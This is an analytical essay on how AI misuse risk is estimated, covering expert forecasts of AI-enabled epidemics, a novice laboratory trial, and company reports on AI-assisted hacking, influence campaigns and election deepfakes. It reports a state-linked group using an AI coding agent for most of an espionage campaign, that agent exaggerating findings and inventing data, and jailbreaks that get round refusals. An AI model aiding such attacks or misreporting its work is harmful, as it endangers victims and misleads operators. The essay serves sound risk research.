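The organizers first need a question precise enough that everyone would later agree on the answer. "Will AI cause a pandemic?" isn't precise enough, because people could argue for years about the cause. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak, from either an accidental or a deliberate release, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028.

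Experts can misread even a careful question. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* describes a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of completing one step of an attack. The organizers told them that the chance was 25% without AI and asked how it would change with AI models of five different levels of ability. For each level, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate alone and write down their reasons, five minutes to discuss it in a small group, and two and a half minutes to revise it. The discussion was meant to share evidence and clear up ambiguities, not to reach agreement.

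Seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question, and the organizers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The average estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve nearly everything on the benchmark. Individual estimates varied widely, so the averages are better evidence that the procedure can work than of the true probabilities.

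A fuller exercise takes much longer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) reports a process that takes weeks or months. For a single ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each, and then complete a second round.

To find out how much AI changes a risk, organizers ask for conditional forecasts, such as the probability of an epidemic if AI reaches a certain score. A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show what the condition would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from politics. Voters may elect the opposition because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy after an opposition victory doesn't mean the victory would harm the economy. Similarly, if AI matches top virologists sooner than expected, it has probably improved at many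 other things too, so a forecaster should raise the estimated risk by more than virology skill alone would justify.

Organizers usually report the median answer. If five people estimate a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the average is about 2.3%. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but if the 10% estimate is right, the median is far too low.

Finally, organizers score the forecasts when the outcomes become known. A forecaster is well calibrated if events that they consider 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is nearly impossible to check for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A century without an epidemic would favour the first forecaster by only about 3.4 to 1. Organizers therefore also ask questions that resolve sooner, and look at what the forecasters who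 answer them most accurately think about the disaster. This assumes that skill at short-term questions carries over to questions about rare disasters.

### An epidemic forecast and an early surprise

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%.

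The participants then considered 13 scenarios about what AI might be able to do by early 2026. In the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, five times the original figure. Several other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, and superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

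A later survey gives a reason to doubt that the risk is now about 1.5%, as the study implies if read literally. After August 2025, when o3 had already passed the threshold, the institute asked 77 forecasters about almost the same event in the same year, and their median was still 0.3%. Differences between the two panels may explain some of the gap. But the first panel may also have imagined that a model able to beat top virologists would be far more useful to an amateur than o3 turned out to be. If so, the 1.5% described a world of rapid progress in many skills, and the test score was only a sign of that progress.

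The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These answers support work on both measures, but they are predictions about scenarios that nobody has observed.

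### GovAI's model of one scenario

A single estimate of the chance of an epidemic hides the reasoning behind it. Righetti instead divided one scenario, an epidemic that a lone attacker or a group of up to five people causes on purpose, into six factors and multiplied them:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share of them who could succeed in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also succeed outside it without being stopped
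- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimated each factor from past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and the institute's 2025 survey. Righetti rated the evidence as strong for the number of people and the number of deaths, moderate for success outside the laboratory, and weak for the other three.

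Because each estimate is uncertain, Righetti gave each factor a range. A computer picked a random value from each range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

Righetti then changed some of the factors to represent a hypothetical AI model that passes two thresholds: in a trial, it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and expert judges rate attack plans written with its help as satisfactory. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates.

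| Estimate (90% range) | Righetti | Median of 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic, without that AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance with that AI and no new safeguards | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, without that AI | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year with that AI and no new safeguards | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

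The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks. They read Righetti's reasoning before answering, and Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored them to its numbers. The superforecasters had also taken part in the 2025 survey that Righetti used as evidence. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For several factors, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

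After estimating each factor, reviewers saw the result the model produced from their numbers and could give a different final answer if it seemed wrong, as several did. They also read summaries of one another's reasons and could revise their estimates. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on the task and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400.

The model is most useful for showing how the factors combine. In Righetti's calculations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only graduates' laboratory success rate rose, to about 10%, and below 33,000 when only their willingness to try rose, to one in a million a year. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. A trial that measures only skill would miss this interaction if better tools also lead more people to try.

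Anyone who disagrees with an estimate can change it in an online version of the model and see how much the result changes. But the ranges are too wide for the headline figures to settle a close decision. Righetti noticed that the reviewers were more uncertain about quantities that are harder to measure. Their typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for the number of deaths.

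The Active Site trial later tested something close to the first threshold. Its results were consistent with a gain of at most about seven percentage points, on tasks that were probably easier than making influenza. Based on the models of mid-2025, there was therefore little reason to move from the first row of the table to the second.

### Forecasts of the Active Site result

That trial also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a rare chance to score forecasts about biological misuse. Before the results were known, it asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. METR (2026) calls such predictions "a very useful reference point", because without them people can easily persuade themselves they expected the result.

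| Median forecast | With AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, who know the work best. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although the survey can't confirm that.

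The differences between the groups are uncertain. If virologists were no different from everyone else, chance would produce a gap as large as theirs about 6.5% of the time for the AI group and 18% of the time for the internet group. The superforecasters' lead over the experts is even less certain. The institute also drew thousands of random samples from its forecasters to test whether the groups' order would change. Superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75% of these samples, so the ranking is plausible but not established.

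The trial was also small, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14% in the internet group, which had no AI, and from about 2% to 13% in the AI group. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group falls within its range, so it may have been right. The overall forecast of 27% for the AI group is far above its range, and even the superforecasters' 16% was too high.

The evidence is less clear on how much AI multiplied success. The overall median forecasts imply a factor of 2.25, and the trial could not rule out factors up to 2.62. A later analysis by Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all the tasks and put the factor for the core tasks at 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' median forecasts imply almost the same factor, 1.33. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do, but they may have judged the AI's relative contribution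 better than the other groups.

### A small change in the epidemic forecast

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine people raised their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 26 lowered it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

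There are good reasons why such a large surprise led to only a modest change. The trial tested novices using 2025 models, whereas the forecast also covers accidents, trained scientists, state programmes and the models that exist in 2028. Laboratory skill is also only one of Righetti's six factors.

The forecasters also saw a weak link between laboratory success and epidemics. When the institute asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without it, their median outbreak estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the perceived risk. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate rose to 1.3%.

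These answers seem hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed but still put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. A jump from 5% to 25% within a year would suggest rapid progress, which might justify the higher risk estimate. But people may also find it hard to keep their beliefs about laboratories consistent with their beliefs about epidemics.

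Before they learned the trial result, the middle half of the forecasters gave outbreak estimates between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. If a safeguard is justified only when the yearly risk exceeds 0.1%, forecasters at the top of that range would consider it worthwhile, while those at the bottom would not. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, so some may have moved towards the group.

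The institute has recorded another testable prediction. The median forecaster expects 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

### Too high in the laboratory, too low on benchmarks

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices. They also expected it to pass the virology test years later than it did, and forecasters have made both kinds of error before.

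In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared forecasts with results across 100 research projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, although larger forecasts tended to go with larger effects. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. These were social science projects, but the Active Site forecasts fit the pattern. Forecasters may overestimate effects because researchers tend to study things they expect to work, and forecasters take the existence of a study as a hint that the treatment works.

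Benchmark results have surprised people in the opposite direction. In a tournament that began in 2022, participants underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters did so the most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Alexander writes that the same thing has happened every year. AI has since solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, though a forecast from summer 2026 that Alexander cites gave it a 5% chance of doing so by the end of the year.

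Superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial and worst on the benchmarks, possibly because they generally expect little to change. That tendency would help them when an experiment finds no effect but hurt them when a technology improves quickly, so their success on one trial is a poor reason to trust their forecasts about the next generation of models.

Both errors could also come from the mistaken belief that a high score on a hard test and practical help for a beginner are closely linked. People who believe this will expect the high score to take a long time because practical help seems far off, and once a model gets the score, they will expect the help to follow. But as METR points out, a benchmark requires only a capable model, while the result of a trial also depends on whether people can use the model well.

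If that explanation is right, users of these forecasts should expect AI to reach a given test score sooner than a panel predicts, but be more sceptical than the panel about how much an AI with that score will help an untrained person. The case for this scepticism rests mainly on one trial, so another trial with stronger models could overturn it.

### Newer panels and automated forecasts

Researchers can check forecasts about cybercrime more often than forecasts about bioterrorism, because the FBI reports cybercrime losses every year. It reported nearly $21 billion for 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert predicted losses of $25 billion for 2026 and $46 billion for 2031 if AI progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the predictions were $31 billion and $70 billion. Only one of these scenarios will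 occur, so the institute will be able to check only one set of predictions, and the difference that experts attribute to AI will remain a matter of judgement.

Frequent surveys of experts are slow and expensive, and some researchers now use AI models instead. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models in place of an expert panel, but cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios matched people's only moderately and tended to be too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a regularly updated dashboard of median forecasts from four leading models, covering risks such as human-caused epidemics and cyber incidents.

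The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But that result covers ordinary questions with known outcomes. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute tested AI models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, which are the ones that connect a test result to a risk.

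## The case for counting real misuse

Forecasters have to guess how many criminals will try to use AI, but a company that runs a chatbot can see some of them trying. People who favour records of real misuse argue that what attackers do is better evidence than what participants in a trial could do. Participants get a set task, a deadline and usually a wage, while attackers have a motive, choose their targets and tools, and face real defences. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument about elections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*: "Instead of speculating about AI's potential, we can look at its real-world impact".

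Records can also reveal uses that nobody thought to test. No benchmark measures how much a model helps a propagandist manage employees, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic who had Claude draft employment contracts and score the work of a radio station's staff.

### Where the records come from

Company threat reports describe selected cases that a developer's investigators found and stopped. Studies of banned accounts cover many more users in less detail. Incident databases collect cases that are already public. Post-election counts list the known AI content from a campaign and sort it by purpose.

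These sources are less independent than they look. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) that it had banned a group of Russian accounts. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on the ban, *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), which combines an AI-written summary with a classification based on a news article. The announcement, the article and the entry all appear to rely on what OpenAI observed, so a researcher who counted them separately would count one campaign three times.

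### An espionage campaign with few confirmed victims

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Investigators confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important decisions.

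One such case is enough to show that a capable group will use a commercial model in a real attack and that some real targets will be breached. A simulated network can't show either. But the 80–90% figure describes how the group divided the work between people and the model, and doesn't measure uplift, because a model can do most of the work in an attack that the group could have carried out without it.

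Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the same work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. That is a large saving in labour, but a state that can hire ten hackers might have carried out the same intrusions anyway. People also built the software that directed Claude, which Klein said was the hardest part. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results.

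Outside experts could not check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces that help others recognize the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders could not tell without indicators whether the same group had attacked them. Beaumont also said that the techniques were all available off the shelf. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really accelerated.

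Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. That protects some potential victims but doesn't let independent researchers test the claims. Anthropic's September 2026 report goes further, with sections on indicators for several of its cases.

Secondhand accounts of a case can also introduce errors. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had breached at least 30 organizations, whereas Anthropic had counted about 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. An incident database that relied on the article would overstate the number of breaches several times over.

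### The study of 832 banned accounts

A single case can't show a trend, so Anthropic's investigators also studied many banned users together. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify under a standard catalogue of attack techniques, so the sample does not represent all banned users or all attackers.

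Each user's risk score, from 0 to 100, was the sum of points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the observed or potential impact. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues add the points because they wanted a user who builds working malware to score highly even if investigators know of no victim. Murray and colleagues instead multiply the steps of an attack, so a step that is certain to fail brings the whole risk to zero. Adding makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but it means the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and the average score could rise without any additional victims.

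Better detection could also produce the rise. Suppose there are 3,000 attackers, of whom 1,000 are medium risk or higher, and the company catches 10% of everyone. It bans 300 users, 33% of them in the riskier group. The next year the attackers are the same, but the company catches 25% of the riskier group and still 10% of the rest. It now bans 450 users, 56% of them in the riskier group. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw more users asking for help inside networks those users had already entered, which suggests some real change, but outsiders can't separate that change from the effect of better detection.

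The study is more useful for describing how attackers work. About 80% of the users misused Claude Code, so a test of chatbot answers would miss how most of them operated. They used AI much more to prepare attacks than to act inside a victim's network. While 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, only 6.5% used it to move from one system to another.

Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. Guru and colleagues infer that the attackers who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. To confirm that, they would need to know what each attacker could have done without AI.

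### How Anthropic tries to measure uplift

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, which the company judges by the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

The evidence for speed includes breaches that took two or three hours. As an example of scale, one French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Anthropic argues that a year earlier, campaigns like this would have required many skilled people.

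These measurements show what attackers did with AI, but investigators have to estimate what the attackers would have done without it. If the activist would have broken into seven of the targets without AI, then AI doubled the number of break-ins, but if the activist would have broken into 13, AI made almost no difference. Investigators who have followed criminals for years may estimate this well, but nobody observed the outcome they are estimating, and their estimates lack the stated ranges and independent second opinions that a structured elicitation would provide.

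One case comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious affairs shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Other things may have changed at the unit too, but it is the same organization doing the same kind of work.

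The cases also do not show how common such misuse is, because Anthropic selected "the most notable and novel threat activity" and says the cases are not typical. None of the hacking operations relied on an entirely new technique. In several of the most serious ones, a person directed every step, so the amount of work an attacker hands over to AI is a poor guide to the damage.

The report also includes five cases in which scientists' work might have supported biological weapons. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, cautioned that "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme (quoted in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). A count of attempts to build a weapon should therefore exclude these five cases.

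### Influence campaigns and their audiences

Influence campaigns leave public traces, so researchers can check whether anybody paid attention. Many use the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. None of the campaigns in OpenAI's first report on such activity, in 2024, scored above two, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

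The amount of content a campaign publishes is a poor guide to its reach. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the content that investigators identified attracted little visible engagement, and the campaign scored two. The propaganda operation in the Central African Republic scored four because a radio station broadcast its material every day.

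In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed campaigns that had reached further. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation with a fake research centre in Latin America. Some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The Iranian operation's social media comments drew few likes, views or replies.

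NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one of the Russian campaigns was the widest-reaching OpenAI had ever found. Its operators said they had tricked Peruvian schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured a controversial nationalist. A Polish news report about one school's event led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who profess support for the nationalist.

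AI seems to have contributed little to that success. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of their work. OpenAI wrote that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, thought AI had helped the Iranians more, because it gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

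The operators' own reports are unreliable evidence of what their operations achieved. NPR notes that the Russians, writing to their bosses, took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI therefore had to look for outside evidence of what had happened.

Most known campaigns have low reach partly because of how companies find them. Anthropic can see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and it stopped several before they had built an audience. Once the material is online, Anthropic can follow it only through public sources. A campaign that avoids detection long enough to win a large following may never enter the sample.

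### Counts of election deepfakes

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use that *WIRED* magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. In 39 of them, they found no intent to deceive. For example, a candidate who had lost his voice openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar with actors, voice impersonators or ordinary editing software would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

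That price is a baseline, which most company threat reports lack. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count from the 2024 US election in which misleading content made without AI was seven times as common as AI content. They conclude that the supply of fakes does not limit political misinformation, since people mostly seek out and believe claims that fit their existing views. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*, likewise found that deceptive examples made up only a fraction of a separate database.

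Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the *WIRED* list may have missed many cases. Another list, which covered a longer period, had 133. Both lists include only fakes that someone noticed and reported. They would also miss private conversations like those that changed opinions in the persuasion experiments, because a voter who talks to a chatbot leaves nothing for a journalist to find. The price of one fake also matters less if an attacker wants thousands of different ones.

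The 2024 figures were soon out of date. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). By early October, Ridout and Franz had found that many such ads did not disclose their use of AI, so even careful trackers may have missed some (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, 2026).

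Spending shows how hard campaigns tried, not whether they changed any votes. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) cites Republican strategists who said campaigns were still learning to use the technology. Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the ads, and the party suffered heavy losses, but it might have lost by more without the ads. A one-percentage-point effect could decide a close race and still be too small to detect in a national result.

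### What the companies miss, and what they gain

A developer sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that attackers increasingly combine several companies' models, so each company may see only a fragment of an operation. A company may see nothing if attackers run a model on their own computers. Anthropic banned a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to build a surveillance system, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

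The attackers who get caught may also be unusual. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with access to private models had little reason to use a closely watched American one, unless it wanted people to notice. If careful attackers avoid monitored services, the records will overrepresent careless ones and those who want attention.

Nobody knows how many people tried, either. If investigators find 20 successful frauds, there may have been 40 attempts or 40,000, so the success rate could be 50% or 0.05%. Victims can report attacks that worked, but few people report a scam they ignored, and a would-be attacker who gives up has no reason to tell anyone.

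Companies have their own interests in these reports. A case that makes a model look powerful can work as advertising, and one that ends in a ban makes the company look vigilant. In its espionage report, Anthropic argues that the abilities the hackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defence, and in its September 2026 report it accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its models. But publishing a case also means admitting that safeguards failed, at least for a while. These motives do not make the accounts false, but they affect which cases companies publish, and readers usually can't see the rest. Security vendors have similar incentives, and the publisher of one widely quoted figure on AI and ransomware later withdrew it.

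### How little three quiet years can show

Even perfect records would help little with rare disasters. Suppose three years pass without an AI-assisted biological attack, and someone would certainly have noticed one. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the highest attack rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of years, which here is one attack a year.

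The rule assumes that attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. For a three-year period, that makes *r* about 1. If attacks occurred once a year on average, one three-year period in 20 would still pass without any.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey put the 2028 risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Three quiet years can hardly distinguish between these figures:

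| Yearly risk | Chance of three years without an event |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.1% |
| 1.5% | 95.6% |
| 10% | 72.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

By the rule of three, lowering the upper limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 quiet years. Yet a 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to 300 expected deaths a year. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, and three years with weaker models are even less informative about the next three with stronger ones.

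Failed attempts would be more informative. If investigators knew of 300 independent attempts and all had failed, the same rule would put the upper limit on the chance of success at 1% per attempt. But the five biological cases show how hard it is to decide what counts as an attempt, and unrecorded attempts may have had different outcomes.

### Harms common enough to count

Defenders of the method can reply that most misuse is common. Fraud, phishing and break-ins happen every day, and chance changes large counts by only a small percentage. If a police force receives 10,000 fraud reports a year, chance will usually move the total by no more than about 2%, so a 10% rise would stand out. With only ten reports a year, chance could move the total by about 60%, and a 10% rise would be impossible to detect.

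A large count can still be biased, though. If 11% of victims report a fraud instead of 10%, the total rises by a tenth with no additional crime. Victims also rarely know whether a criminal used AI. The FBI's yearly totals for cybercrime losses can therefore help show whether the problem is growing, but not how much of the growth is due to AI.

Even so, such totals can be used to test a prediction that experiments can't. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, AI-tailored phishing emails drew more clicks than generic ones. If criminals adopted them widely and losses stayed flat for several years, banks, spam filters or victims would probably be stopping the extra attacks before any money moved.

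## Why results on paper and in the laboratory differ

Biological attacks are too rare for attack counts to show how much AI helps novices with dangerous biology, so estimates have to come from experiments. Two experiments that appeared within days of each other in February 2026 seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on written and computer tasks, but in the Active Site trial, AI barely changed how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks.

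*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the two results as complementary and concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are "breaking down faster than the physical ones". This would mean that the novices in the laboratory knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it. There are at least three other explanations. Each predicts something different for newer models, and more than one may be true.

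| Explanation of the gap | Prediction for novices with newer models |
|---|---|
| They lack hands-on skill | They plan better, but about as few of them finish |
| The models gave wrong advice | More of them finish, because the advice has improved |
| They used the models poorly | More of them finish if they have become better users, or if newer models demand less skill |
| The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit | Nothing specific, since a larger trial would have found the benefit even with the 2025 models |

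### A fourfold gain that left most answers wrong

Arithmetic explains part of the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, so they still got about five in six answers wrong. The main laboratory measure was success at three whole tasks, each involving many decisions.

Suppose a procedure requires three correct decisions in a row, and novices get each one right 5% of the time without AI and 17% of the time with it. AI then raises their chance of getting all three right about 39-fold, but only to 0.5%, so a trial with 77 people in each group would probably have no successes in either. In real laboratory work, people have a better chance because they can notice a failure and try again, but a large relative gain on single questions can still lead to very few finished procedures.

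Multiples are also hard to compare when the baselines differ. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, so AI could not have quadrupled that rate. The rate was about 13 percentage points higher with AI, slightly more than the gain on the written tasks, although the cell culture difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The odds ratio, which has no such ceiling, was about 1.8 for cell culture and 4.16 for the written tasks. The gap between written and laboratory results is therefore still present for this task, but smaller than the headline results suggest.

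### What a small trial could have missed

The Active Site trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues estimated that it had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had tripled the odds of completing the core tasks.

Low statistical power can explain why the trial didn't confirm a small benefit, but the trial would probably have detected one as large as the benefit on paper. If AI had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, and 17 or 18 people would have succeeded instead of four. The trial had a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

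### Advice that novices could not check

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told *The Economist* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The magazine's article, *Bio hazards* (2026), adds that this would hurt novices most because people who need a model's help are badly placed to notice when it is wrong.

Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, while a novice in a laboratory first has to work out what to ask. On one of the trial's tasks, people with AI reached their first decisions sooner than people without it but were correct about as often.

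The evidence in a benchmark may also be cleaner than the evidence in a working laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine laboratory tasks because older tests relied on charts and images chosen for scientific papers. Everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. A model that reads a published chart correctly may still mislead a beginner who sends it a blurred photograph.

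### The recount from laboratory notebooks

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, used the trial's records to find out where people with AI had gone wrong. They concentrated on one planning subtask that required no laboratory work. Participants had to get it right to complete the larger task, the team expected AI to be good at it, and the notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check.

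According to the original coding, 56 people with AI passed the subtask. Only 12 of them completed the task, a 21% success rate for the hands-on stage. It looked as if the other 44 had started with a sound plan and failed to carry it out, which supported the view that novices lack practical skill.

But the original coding had given some people credit for a correct plan that they never used. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone according to what their notebooks recorded for their last attempt, and found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Among those 29, the same 12 successes give a success rate of 41%. Much of what had looked like clumsiness was therefore bad planning, and the chat transcripts showed that the models had often given incorrect advice.

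The 41% is an upper figure. The 29 people who planned correctly may have been more careful or more able than the other 27, who might have failed in the laboratory even with a good plan. If all 27 had failed there, the success rate for the whole group of 56 would still be 21%. It would reach 41% only if the 27 were as capable in the laboratory as the 29. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the 27 would have done.

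Coding people by their last attempt may also inflate the figure. If someone began with a sound plan, failed to carry it out, and then switched to an unsound one, the recount would treat that as a planning failure, even though poor hands-on work caused the switch. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval around 41% runs from about 26% to 59%.

Readers should treat the recount as cautiously as any unregistered analysis, because the team chose the subtask and defined failure after it knew the trial's outcome. The new rule has a good justification, since what people did in the laboratory is better evidence of their plan than what they had considered doing. But SecureBio had published an essay playing down the importance of tacit knowledge nine days earlier, and Nelly Mak was an author of both. An independent team should repeat the recount.

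The recount also explains why few people with AI finished, which is a separate question from why AI gave them no advantage. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports success rates on the task of 16% with AI and 18% without it. If better advice had given the other 27 people a sound plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 11 more successes and the AI group's rate would have risen to 30%. That 12-point lead over the internet-only group would have been borderline statistically significant in a trial of this size. If none of the 27 had the practical skill to finish, better advice would not have added any successes.

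### Whether newer models still give bad advice

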